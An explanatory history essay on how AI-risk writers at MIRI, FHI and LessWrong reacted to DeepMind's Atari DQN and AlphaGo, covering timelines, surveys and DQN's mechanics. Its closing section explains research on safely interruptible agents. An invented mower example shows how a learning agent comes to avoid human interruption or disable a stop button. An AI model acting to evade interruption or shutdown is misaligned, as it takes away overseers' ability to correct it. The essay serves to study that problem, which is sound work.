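# How AI-risk writers reacted to deep reinforcement learning, from Atari to AlphaGo

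## The writers, and what they expected before 2013

Deep reinforcement learning trains a many-layered neural network to choose actions by rewarding good outcomes. In December 2013 DeepMind, a small London company that Google bought a month later, described a program that used this method to learn to play Atari video games from the screen image alone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, combined deep networks with an older search method. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016, and Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. A small group of people had been writing for a decade or more about the possibility that AI would one day outstrip human ability and do great harm, and these results bore on questions on which they had already taken positions in print.

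One of those matters was when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. AGI is an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. A person's timeline is their estimate of when AGI will arrive, and the most useful timelines give probabilities by date. The other matter was AGI's architecture, which might be a large trained neural network, a system whose designers understand its reasoning formally, or something nobody has thought of.

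Expectations about when AGI will arrive and how it will be built can change separately. Someone who in 2012 gave even odds to AGI by 2050, and expected programmers to build it out of explicit reasoning, could see a network learn Atari games and change their view of the design but not the date. Someone else might have favored neural networks all along and learned only that they were improving faster than expected. The design hardly matters for pure forecasting. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) sets out to forecast what machines will be able to do and leaves aside how they will do it. The design matters a great deal to anyone trying to make the system safe, since you may learn very little about millions of learned weights from a theorem about an ideal reasoner. The two expectations are still somewhat linked. A person who thinks AGI requires a mathematical discovery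 loses a reason for a late date once existing methods start to look sufficient.

### The institutions and the people

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and at first it aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. According to MIRI's own history, written long afterwards, Yudkowsky had realised by 2003 that giving such a system humane values would be a separate problem, and the institute turned most of its research to that. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy says the institute spent the next several years mostly on writing, persuading intellectuals and co-hosting a conference, then shifted to highly theoretical technical research in 2013, the year it took its present name. Luke Muehlhauser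 was executive director from 2011 to 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's timeline of the institute. Nate Soares, a former software engineer, succeeded him.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford, in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician, worked there on AI forecasting and on how to control advanced systems.

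LessWrong is a public forum for essays on reasoning and AI. It grew out of posts that Yudkowsky wrote from 2006 onwards, many of them on Robin Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who was also a research associate of FHI, became Yudkowsky's most persistent opponent on how AI would develop. In late 2008 the two argued at length over "foom", a very fast rise of one AI system from modest to overwhelming ability. Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist trained at Berkeley who later worked at OpenAI, wrote on LessWrong and his own blog, and disagreed with MIRI for different reasons from Hanson's.

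These writers had ties to one another. Bostrom edited Yudkowsky's work, Armstrong wrote with a MIRI researcher, and Hanson argued with Yudkowsky on a blog they shared. If several of them held the same view in 2013, their agreement is weaker evidence for it than agreement among strangers would be.

### Timelines in 2012 and 2013

Muehlhauser's *When Will AI Be Created?*, which MIRI published in May 2013, is the clearest statement of the institute's position before the Atari paper. It opens with a 2009 video conversation in which Yudkowsky said it seemed obvious that someone would build a self-improving AI within "one to ten decades". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at MIT, thought a few thousand years was more reasonable. Muehlhauser himself thought nobody could be confident, by which he meant 70% sure, either that AI would come within 30 years or that it would take more than 100.

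Muehlhauser held that a reasonable person should have P(T < 30) below 0.7 and P(T > 100) below 0.7, where T is the number of years from 2013 until AI arrives. He thought this constrained his views "quite a lot". It ruled out a confident forecast of Aaronson's thousands of years, but a forecaster could satisfy both conditions while giving AI before 2043 a probability of either 10% or 65%. A forecaster could therefore have moved from 10% to 65% because of Atari or AlphaGo without contradicting the post. Yudkowsky's range of one to ten decades, counted from 2009, runs from 2019 to 2109 and is no easier to prove wrong.

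Muehlhauser was cautious partly because he doubted that experts could forecast AI at all. He relied on Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI*, which collected 95 dated predictions and found that the experts contradicted one another. He also doubted forecasts based on hardware trends, because faster computers do not supply the missing software. In a footnote he repeated an earlier remark that AI probably needs fundamental mathematical insights, which are very hard to predict. His uncertainty about timelines therefore rested partly on a view about AI architecture. If AGI turned out to need mostly larger networks and more computing power, this source of uncertainty would shrink.

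He also described a 1989 survey by David Levy, a chess master who wrote about computer chess. Levy asked participants at the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion. One of the 43 named the right year, 1997. Thirteen guessed too early, 28 guessed too late and one said never. Futurists who had extended the trend in chess programs' playing strength came close. Muehlhauser concluded that it might be worth looking for a measure on which progress is regular enough to extrapolate and a given score reliably implies that general AI has arrived. He knew of none. Progress in chess was regular enough, but no level of play reliably implied general AI, and a reader of his post would have had to ask whether the same was true of Go.

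*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) is the best source for probabilities by date. It was published in 2016, but Vincent Müller, a philosopher, and Bostrom sent out the questionnaire between November 2012 and May 2013, and every group had received it months before the Atari paper. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". This is close to AGI, but it is defined by jobs rather than intellectual tasks. Respondents assumed that science would continue without major disruption and named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine existing.

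| Group | Asked | Replies | Median year, 10% | Median year, 50% | Median year, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | November 2012 | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Attendees of two AGI conferences in Oxford | December 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | April 2013 | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
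| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | May 2013 | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

"Around 2050" is probably a fairer summary of what working AI researchers expected than the combined median of 2040, though only 55 of the 350 people in the two professional groups answered. Of the 170 replies, 72 came from people who had travelled to a conference on building general AI. Their median was 2040, while the other groups' medians fell between 2048 and 2050. The averages also leave out everyone who ticked "never", which seven respondents did for the 50% question and 28 for the 90% question. The mean for the 50% question is 2081, four decades after the median, because a few respondents chose very distant years.

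Sceptics may have been less likely to respond, which is a real concern. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents for answers and got three. Those answers gave no sign that sceptics had stayed away, but they are too few to rule it out.

The survey's median respondent gave a 10% chance that, if high-level machine intelligence were developed, machines would greatly surpass humans in most professions within two years, and a 75% chance that they would within thirty. Yudkowsky expected a much more abrupt change, writing in 2008 that sharp jumps in intelligence were likely.

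### Architecture

Yudkowsky had published his doubts about neural networks years before Atari, most fully in his chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. He compared the early hope that a layered network would simply turn out "intelligent" to alchemy, because the people who held it could not say why it should work. His main complaint concerned safety. He wrote that users of a neural network have no idea how it reaches its decisions and cannot easily find out, whereas a safe AI, in his sense, would have to preserve its goal exactly while rewriting itself many times. He did not claim there that networks could never reach general intelligence. He allowed that researchers might build AI by accumulating working algorithms they did not understand, that faster hardware would make this easier, and that the field could end up with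 powerful techniques that were useless for building a safe system. He did not favor logic over networks either. In *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, a post of 17 November 2008 (reposted for discussion by the LessWrong user MinibearRex in 2012), he treated them as two designs among many.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had objected to a draft of the chapter in 2006. In e-mails to Hibbard, Yudkowsky maintained that the problem he described applied to supervised learning (training on labelled examples) and reinforcement learning in general. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had shown only that primitive networks fail, such as one that cannot tell a human from a smiley face. Their disagreement matters for interpreting later reactions, because a much more capable network should have weakened Yudkowsky's case if Hibbard was right, but made the danger more pressing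 and left the argument unchanged if Yudkowsky was.

Researchers in general did not agree on one approach. Müller and Bostrom let respondents tick every approach they thought might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence. Cognitive science came top with 47.9%, followed by artificial neural networks with 39.6%, methods "currently completely unknown" with 32.5% and logic-based systems with 21.3%. Müller and Bostrom admit that the list was eclectic, so the exact order means little. Their more useful finding is that, in this sample, the approaches people ticked had no relevant correlation with the years they named.

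MIRI's research plan fitted Yudkowsky's doubts. In a strategy conversation on 27 October 2013 (transcript in Open Philanthropy 2013), he proposed gathering people who could map the theoretical problems that had to be solved before anyone could build a safe AI, finding the money to pay them, and holding workshops. His next task was to write up open problems quickly, "maybe on Facebook for the first draft". Within about a year this work had become the agent foundations programme, which covered the mathematics of reliable reasoning and decision-making in advanced agents.

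### What counts as an update

These writers call a change of belief in response to evidence an "update", a word they take from Bayesian statistics. Many people now remember AlphaGo as the moment they changed their minds, or accuse others of having failed to. Memory is a poor guide to what anyone believed in 2015, so a public update has to be judged by what the person said, when they said it, where others could read it, and what changed afterwards in their forecasts or research plans. Recollections from years later are weaker evidence. Where no text survives, whether someone updated remains an open question, because much of this conversation took place in offices, in private e-mail and on Facebook.

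How far a belief ought to move is a matter of arithmetic, and an invented example is enough to show it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to short timelines and 80% to long ones. A program then wins at some difficult game. The forecaster thinks such a win had a 60% chance of happening by now if timelines are short and a 30% chance if they are long, so the evidence is twice as likely on the short view. Bayes's rule weights each view by how well it predicted the result:

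P(short | win) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.12 / 0.36 ≈ 33%

The forecaster's probability of short timelines rises from 20% to 33%. Long timelines are still twice as likely, so someone who updated correctly might sound to an impatient listener as if nothing had happened. If the program had failed, the same figures would have lowered the probability to 12.5%. Anyone who would have found a failure reassuring should therefore be somewhat more concerned after a success.

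The size of the update depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, not on how impressive the win looked. If the forecaster had thought the win 95% likely on either view, they should not update their timeline at all. The same win could still be strong evidence about architecture. Suppose it was five times more likely in a world where AGI will be a trained network than in one where it will not. A forecaster who gave trained networks a 20% chance before the win should then give them about 56%, without changing their timeline.

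## The Atari results of 2013 to 2015 and the quiet response to them

DeepMind named its Atari-playing system the deep Q-network, or DQN. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) tested it on seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. DQN received the screen image, changes in the score, a signal when a game ended and the set of possible moves. Nobody told it what a ball or a paddle was, or what any of the moves did.

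### How DQN works

The program first shrinks each frame to a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the latest four, because one still picture cannot show which way a ball is travelling. A neural network takes this stack as input and outputs one number for each action the game allows. The seven games allow between four and 18 actions. The number for an action, written Q(s, a), estimates the total reward the program can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. Reward means points, except that during training Mnih and colleagues counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1, whatever its size. They also multiplied each reward by γ, a number below 1, for every step of delay.

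The program usually takes the action with the highest number, but sometimes it moves at random so that it can discover good moves it has wrongly rated low. Mnih and colleagues began with entirely random play and cut the share of random moves to 10% over the first million frames.

The estimates start out meaningless. To improve them DQN uses Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan had described in 1992. After an action the program has a reward r and a new situation s′, and it computes a target for the estimate it has just acted on:

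y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over every action a′ available in the new situation. The target y is therefore the reward received, r, plus the network's own discounted estimate of the reward from the rest of the game. If the game has ended, the target is r alone. Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between y and Q(s, a).

In an invented example from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the network's estimate for moving left is 2.0. The program moves left, the ball breaks a brick, and r is 1. In the new situation the estimates are 1.5 for left, 2.0 for staying and 1.8 for right, so the maximum is 2.0. With γ at 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.8, which is 0.8 above the old estimate. If the training step closes a tenth of that gap, the estimate for moving left rises to 2.08. Over many such steps, the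 value of a reward spreads back from the moment of scoring to the moves that led to it.

Training on each step as it happens works badly because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and a program that currently plays mostly on the left of the screen gets most of its training data from there. DQN therefore keeps its most recent million frames of play in memory and trains on random batches of 32 stored steps. Long-Ji Lin had used this technique, called experience replay, to train robots in 1993.

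Another difficulty is that the network computes its targets from its own estimates. The screens before and after the brick breaks look much alike, so a training step that raises the first estimate to 2.08 will probably raise the second by about as much. The target then moves from 2.8 to 1 + 0.9 × 2.08 = 2.87, rising as the estimate approaches it. In the 2015 version, DeepMind used a separate copy of the network, the target network, to compute targets and refreshed it only once every 10,000 updates, so the target in the example stays at 2.8 between refreshes.

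### The scores

Mnih and colleagues compared DQN with earlier learning programs and with an expert human player. The human score for each game was the player's median after about two hours of play.

| Game | Random play | Best earlier learning program | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
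| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN outscored the human player on Breakout, Enduro and Pong. Mnih and colleagues call its play on Beam Rider close to human, which is generous, since it scored 55% of the human's total. On Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders it scored between 6% and 16% of the human's total, which they attribute to those games needing a strategy that extends over long time scales. The table leaves out an evolutionary method that they scored only on its best episode. That episode beat DQN's best on Space Invaders, so they claim a record on six games rather than seven.

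The scores arguably mattered less than the fact that one design produced them all. Earlier programs relied on features that people had engineered for Atari, such as subtracting the background and treating each screen colour as a separate channel. DQN used no such features, and its settings were the same for every game except Space Invaders, where it looked at every third frame instead of every fourth because the blinking lasers were otherwise invisible to it. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, though people sometimes misremember a single network that could play them all.

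DeepMind's second paper appeared in *Nature* in February 2015 and extended the test to 49 games. DQN performed at a level comparable to a professional games tester across the set, and it reached more than 75% of the tester's score on 29 games. It scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb down ladders and get past a rolling skull to reach a key before earning any points. A program that starts with random moves almost never gets that far. Every reward is then 0, the network's discounted estimates of future reward soon fall to 0 as well, and it has nothing to learn from. A person does better because they can guess what a key is for. In *From Pixels to Actions*, DeepMind's account for general readers, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) made a similar point about Breakout, which people pick up quickly because they already know how to bounce a ball off a wall.

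The passage on theory may be the most interesting part of the 2013 paper for someone with a view about AGI's architecture. Researchers had known since the 1990s that Q-learning with a neural network can diverge, meaning that its estimates keep growing instead of settling, and most had turned to simpler linear methods with better guarantees. Mnih and colleagues saw no divergence in their experiments, but acknowledged that they had no theoretical guarantee against it. The main techniques they used were about twenty years old. Their results were modest evidence against Muehlhauser's suspicion that AI needed new mathematics, since old methods with a bigger network and faster hardware had worked better than theory could guarantee. The results were not reassuring about safety, because DQN was much the kind of powerful but poorly understood technique that had worried Yudkowsky.

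### Google's purchase and the ethics board

Writers on AI risk responded more visibly to Google's purchase of DeepMind than to the Atari paper. Google confirmed the deal on 26 January 2014. In a news report the next day, *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, Hustad counted it as Google's ninth robotics-oriented acquisition in little more than a year and reported that Google was setting up an AI ethics board as part of the deal. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked what had worried DeepMind so much that it insisted on the board. They could not tell whether it was a routine precaution or a last attempt to save humanity.

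The same question dominated LessWrong. The opening post of *Google may be trying to take over the world*, a thread from that January, listed the purchase with Google's other robotics, machine-learning and life-extension ventures and asked whether anyone had politely talked to the company about how to avoid accidentally killing everyone. Several people replied that DeepMind was already aware of the danger. Shane Legg, one of its founders, had written about the dangers of advanced AI, and Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to MIRI, had ties to the company. One commenter added that FHI had already spoken to DeepMind about safety standards.

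Only a few of the comments relate to when AGI will come or what it will look like. One user thought that buying AGI start-ups and setting their programmers to work on smart cars would be a good way to delay a dangerous AI. If this is a view about timelines, it suggests a later date, based on how Google would employ people rather than on what DQN could do. Another user quoted Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which said that, as far as he knew, the AGI research Google was funding was "blue-sky work on basic algorithms". Nobody in the thread asked whether he would still say so now that Google had bought a company whose declared aim was AGI.

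The commenter who came closest to judging the technology described DeepMind's game-playing AI as an intermediate step towards the company's long-term ambitions, and thought such work "probably more relevant progress toward AGI than, say, OpenCog". OpenCog, led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, was a project to build general intelligence by combining many different components. The commenter was expressing a view about architecture, favouring learning from games over a rival design, but gave no sign of ever having thought otherwise.

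A critic of MIRI made a more developed argument about design without mentioning Atari. The critic imagined several teams designing the first nuclear power stations, with one team insisting that any reactor will explode like a bomb unless it has a very fast control system. The blueprints show that every other team's reactor loses power as it heats up, which makes such an explosion impossible, so the worried team's warning describes only its own design. On this view, MIRI's fears applied to the kind of AI it imagined and perhaps not to the kind companies were building. DQN was the obvious test of the analogy, since it was a working agent that pursued reward and came from a laboratory aiming at AGI, but neither the critic nor anyone defending MIRI used it.

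*Huffington Post article on DeepMind requested AI ethics*, another LessWrong thread, followed a few days later. A user had asked Legg for a new interview to follow one from 2011, and he had declined because DeepMind was not talking to the media. The user posted the unanswered questions, asking whether Legg's opinion of the risks had changed, what he could say about the ethics board, how far people at DeepMind and Google agreed with MIRI, and whether Google would create an AGI. The user did not mention the Atari program or ask for a date in any of them. Other users argued about whether the board could influence Google's founders, and one did not expect it to matter unless DeepMind joined Google X, the company's experimental division.

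MIRI's institutional response had the same emphasis. In its newsletter of 17 February 2014, Muehlhauser called the purchase, at about $400 million, the big AI news of the previous month. He told readers that Legg took the risks of AI "quite seriously" and was far from the only safety-conscious person at DeepMind. His item does not mention what the company had built. That is perhaps not surprising in a newsletter, and MIRI had good reason to care about the ethics board because it worried about who would control AGI. But the item is evidence only that MIRI believed DeepMind was important.

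### The second paper, and Cannell's essay

The first paper had also attracted little notice outside this circle. The psychology and neuroscience blog Mind Hacks discussed it in a post titled *pwned by a self learning ai* on 21 January 2015, more than a year after the paper came out. The blogger had found it through a link in a magazine profile of Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and called it a "barely mentioned study which may herald a quiet revolution in artificial intelligence".

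The *Nature* paper came out a month later, and newspapers covered it. On LessWrong, a user shared a link to DeepMind's code and then went straight on to another paper from the same month, in which a neural network had apparently exceeded human accuracy at recognizing images. Similar results were arriving quickly, and it was not obvious in early 2015 that Atari deserved more attention than the rest.

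In *Google DeepMind's new Video Game AI*, Goertzel explained why the work had not changed his mind about AI architecture. He was not a neutral judge, since DeepMind's approach competed with his own. He admired the work and called it progress on the earlier demonstration, but not a breakthrough. He argued that simple video games are a small, constrained world, where a system can succeed while ignoring much that an agent in the real world would have to handle. DeepMind had not tuned its program to any one game, but it could still have tuned it to games of that type. Goertzel said he would have been swayed by a system that learned in a new domain, not just a new game. He thought deep reinforcement learning was a moderate-sized fraction of what human-level intelligence requires.

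Jacob Cannell, a LessWrong contributor, made the most direct argument in the other direction. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015), posted by the start of July that year, he disputed a theory that LessWrong had absorbed from evolutionary psychology, that the brain is a collection of specialized modules designed by evolution for particular tasks. Cannell held that almost everything in the mind is learned, and that we inherit mainly the learning machinery, a system of rewards, and a rough initial layout. Much of his evidence came from biology. When experimenters rerouted the visual nerves of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, that part learned to process vision. Some blind people have learned to navigate by echoes, using brain regions that normally serve sight.

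Cannell then turned to deep learning. Simple learning algorithms on fast hardware had come to dominate benchmarks in vision, speech and now Atari, and he took this as proof that such methods were "a path (and perhaps the only viable path) to AGI". "Proof" is much too strong, because success at Atari proves only that a simple learner can master some Atari games, and Goertzel disputed the step from there to general intelligence. Cannell's view was more reasonable as a claim about which way the evidence pointed. He concluded that an AGI would probably resemble the brain in design, and that what it learned would depend on its training data. He proposed making it safe by educating it in simulated worlds, without letting it know they were simulated.

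Cannell also argued that AGI "could be surprisingly close", because a single graphics processor (GPU) could train a network with about 10 billion connections, so a large organization might soon be able to match the brain. He gave no year or probability. A commenter on his essay calculated that if the brain has 150 trillion connections, matching it would take 15,000 GPUs, and that research by trial and error might need ten or a hundred times more. A hundred times more is 1.5 million GPUs, a requirement that would not have put AGI close in 2015. Both arguments assume that an artificial connection is roughly equivalent to a biological one, which nobody knew to be true.

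Cannell says in the essay that he had come to a similar view "some time ago" and treats the recent results as further support, so it does not record a change in his own views. It may have changed other people's. One commenter called it the best case for near AI they had read so far, and several wanted it moved to the more prominent part of the site. In July 2015 someone linked to it in the discussion of MIRI's summer fundraiser, where people who followed MIRI could have seen it.

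Cannell thought the evidence of the previous four years favoured Hanson over Yudkowsky in the foom debate. Hanson had predicted that superintelligent systems would owe their abilities mostly to accumulated content and computing power, and little to new architectures, and deep learning seemed to fit that prediction. A commenter objected that Hanson's picture of the mind had been closer to the modular theory that Cannell rejected. Cannell's conclusion also contains some tension, since he thought AGI might appear suddenly, which was closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

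### Reasons for a small update

The first critical reply to Cannell made the best short argument against reading too much into the Atari results. The commenter wrote that deep learning methods start with weak assumptions about the world and make up for it with enormous amounts of data. DQN needed days of continuous simulated play to reach scores that were superhuman on some games and below human on others. In the *Nature* paper, it played each game for the equivalent of about 38 days, while the human tester had practised for about two hours. An emulator can supply as much experience as the available computing power allows, but most real-world tasks have no emulator. The commenter was disputing Cannell's theory of the brain, but the point also applies to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Another LessWrong user argued that deep learning still had no efficient way to store long-term memories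 of a complex, partly hidden environment, and that solving such problems would take new hard-wired designs, not just larger networks.

Mnih and colleagues themselves described a further reason for caution. About twenty years earlier, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon had reached superhuman strength at backgammon, using a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning on games against itself. When researchers tried the same method on chess, Go and checkers, the results were disappointing, and many concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force a program to explore. Someone who remembered this in December 2013 could sensibly wait to see whether Atari was a special case too. Waiting was harder to justify by February 2015, because the same design had worked on dozens of quite different games.

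These are mostly reasons not to change a timeline. They are weaker reasons to ignore the Atari results when thinking about architecture, since a method that wastes data and plans poorly can still be an early version of the one that eventually works. MIRI could have used the result to ask whether its new agent foundations programme would apply to a trained network.

No record has come to light of Yudkowsky or MIRI publicly drawing any such conclusion at the time. In January 2016, while writing about AlphaGo, Yudkowsky described one network architecture learning many old computer games as "a previous real sign" that AGI might be near. That was 25 months after the first Atari paper and 11 months after the second. Without a text from those months, we can't tell whether he saw the result as a sign when it appeared or only after AlphaGo.

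## The Future of Humanity Institute: Bostrom's Go forecast and work with DeepMind

In *Superintelligence*, his book about machines that greatly outperform people, FHI's Bostrom (2014) estimated how long Go programs would need to beat the world champion. The estimate is only two sentences in a table, but anyone could check it against events in 2016. The same chapter gives his views on neural networks and on the date of AGI, so we can ask which of those views the outcome gave him reason to change.

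### Bostrom's position in 2014

Bostrom described neural networks as one of the methods that revived AI in the 1990s, after programs built from hand-written rules had disappointed. A network could learn to distinguish submarines from sea life by their sonar signals without anyone first defining the categories. But he declined to rank networks above other techniques. He argued that many learning methods are special cases of one mathematical framework, and that all of AI can be seen as an attempt to approximate an ideal Bayesian agent. Such an agent gives a probability to every way the world could be, revises those probabilities by Bayes's rule after each observation, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could run it, because even a single screen of a million pixels, each on or off, has 2^1,000,000 possible states, which Bostrom says is more than all the computations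 anyone expects to take place in the observable universe.

Bostrom therefore saw AI as a search for workable shortcuts to this ideal. On that view, DQN is one more shortcut, and its success at Atari is some evidence about which shortcuts work well, but it does not settle which methods AGI will use. His table of game-playing programs has twelve entries, none for Atari, perhaps because the first Atari paper came out only months before the book.

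Bostrom also considered ways to reach superhuman intelligence without designing an AI. A review on the website Fourmilab describes several, including scanning and emulating a whole human brain, building hardware that works like brain tissue, and selecting embryos for intelligence. Brundage, a policy researcher who later worked at FHI, notes in his review that Bostrom argued that AI was the most plausible route.

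In the survey Bostrom had run with Müller, the median answers gave human-level machine intelligence a 90% chance of existing by 2075. That seemed too high to Bostrom, even for 2100. He gave no median year of his own and said only that there might reasonably be "a fairly sizeable chance" of it by mid-century. However, he expected superintelligence to follow human-level machines sooner than the respondents did.

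Bostrom had also already published a reason not to make too much of a win at Go. People had once supposed that a program would need a high degree of general intelligence to play chess like a grandmaster, but a special-purpose algorithm on a fast computer was enough, and the resulting program could do nothing else. One could therefore expect a champion Go program to be equally narrow. But Bostrom drew a second lesson from chess that points the other way. Since such a simple algorithm could master chess, he thought it tempting to speculate that an undiscovered simple algorithm might be enough for general reasoning.

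### The forecast and the result

Bostrom wrote that the Zen series of Go programs had reached the grade of 6 dan in fast games by 2012, the level of a very strong amateur. Zen combined machine learning with Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by sampling promising lines of play instead of examining all of them. Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year, and Bostrom wrote that if this continued, they "might beat the human world champion in about a decade".

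AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015, and Silver and Hassabis (2016) made the system public in *AlphaGo* on 27 January 2016. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. That was under two years after Bostrom's book came out, but his trend started from 2012, so it is fairer to compare his forecast of ten years with the roughly four it took. Lee was not the top-ranked player at the time. AlphaGo did not beat the top-ranked player until May 2017, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, but the forecast was much too late even on that stricter reading of "world champion".

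Bostrom's forecast was also ordinary for its time. Conn (2016), in *The Human Dethroning Continues*, an article for the Future of Life Institute (a separate organisation from FHI), reported that at the end of 2015 most AI experts outside DeepMind still expected Go to take at least another decade. Bostrom was more careful, since he made his decade conditional on a rate of improvement and attached no probability to it. Strictly speaking, his forecast did not fail, because its condition was not met.

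This defence is correct but doesn't help much, since a forecast that stops applying whenever progress speeds up gives no warning of the case that matters most. Muehlhauser had noted that futurists who extended the trend in computer chess came close to the right year. Extending the trend in Go gave the wrong answer because DeepMind did something Zen's makers had not been doing. Miles Brundage mentions in the Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that a new experimental version of Zen briefly reached the 7 dan range in January 2016, so the older programs may have been improving more slowly than Bostrom assumed just as AlphaGo overtook them.

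Bostrom's mistaken Go forecast was good evidence that learning methods were improving faster than he had thought. Whether that brought AGI closer depends on how much Go has in common with the rest of intelligence, and the chess example had already made him doubt that board games have much in common with it. He could consistently have accepted that he was wrong about Go and left his AGI timeline nearly unchanged.

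The 2016 paperback repeats the Go forecast unchanged. Its pages date from 2 February 2016, six days after DeepMind's announcement, which was probably too late to revise the table containing the forecast. The publisher added an afterword, and Bostrom gave interviews to *WIRED* and the *Guardian* early that year, so the old table isn't evidence that he had nothing to say about AlphaGo.

### What FHI researchers said about AlphaGo

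The clearest public comment from FHI came from Anders Sandberg, who studied future technologies there. Le Roux (2016) quoted him in *Rise of the Machines*, a report for the news agency AFP, on 12 March, the day Lee lost his third game and the match. Sandberg said AlphaGo's victory was "not the beginning of the end of humanity", at least if people aimed for AI that was safe and beneficial, not merely capable. He thought such systems needed a lot more research before anyone could trust them. He also expected the victory to become commonplace quickly, as the one in chess had, and suggested that people don't notice the AI that changes the world, such as in shipping logistics and stock trading, because they call it automation.

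Sandberg discussed what the match meant, but he gave no date or probability for AGI, before or after, and did not say that the result had surprised him. Le Roux's report also quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who did not work at FHI and who came much closer to publicly revising his expectations. Russell said that existing methods were more powerful than researchers had first thought, and that progress "much faster than expected" made the question of the long-term outcome more urgent. No comment on AlphaGo from those months by Stuart Armstrong, FHI's specialist in AI forecasting, has been found.

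Others used Bostrom's older arguments to interpret the match. The World Economic Forum's *Can artificial intelligence be ethical?* (April 2016) discussed AlphaGo alongside Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to make racist remarks within a day of its release. Microsoft turned Tay off, but the article cited *Superintelligence* for the argument that an intelligent machine may not always be so easy to turn off. By then Armstrong was working on a version of that problem with someone at DeepMind.

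### How an agent learns to avoid interruption

Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Armstrong presented *Safely Interruptible Agents* at a conference in June 2016. They considered an agent that learns from reward while a person supervises it and sometimes presses a button to stop a harmful action. If interruptions reduce its reward, the agent may learn to avoid the situations where people interrupt it, or to disable the button. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it.

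Whether an agent passes depends on a small detail of its learning rule. DQN's rule, Q-learning, sets its target at the reward plus the discounted estimate for the best action available in the new situation. A related rule called Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, a′, even if it is not the best:

y = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

The name stands for state, action, reward, state, action.

In an invented example, a robot mower can each day either mow the front lawn for a reward of 6, or go to the back lawn for no reward and then mow there for 10. On half the days, children are playing at the back, and the owner overrides the mower and sends it home with no reward. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

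The Q-learning target for going to the back is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. It is still 9 on days when the owner intervenes, because mowing is still the best action available on the back lawn, whatever the mower ends up doing. Since 9 is more than 6, the mower keeps going to the back and letting the owner send it home. The Sarsa target is 9 on quiet days and 0.9 × 0 = 0 on the others. The estimate settles around 4.5, which is less than 6, so the mower learns to avoid interruption by staying at the front, even though it has no concept of interruption.

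Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa so too. The modified rule computes the target from the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption, instead of the one the operator imposed. In the example, the target on an interrupted day goes back to 9. They also extended the idea to an idealised learner that would need unlimited computing power. This learner is much closer to the abstract agents MIRI studied than to anything DeepMind had built.

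The result covers only interruptions in which the operator takes over the agent's choice of action, so it doesn't show that Q-learning agents will always let people switch them off. If the owner picks up the mower and puts it in the shed, and the mower records the shed as the situation that followed, the best action available there is worth nothing and Q-learning lowers its estimate too. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, to an agent that continues to try every action in every situation, so the operator can't interrupt every visit to the back lawn from the start. The proof for Q-learning covers a version that keeps a separate estimate for each situation and action. DQN replaces those estimates with a network, and Mnih and colleagues had no guarantee that the network's estimates would settle.

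### Human oversight on Atari games

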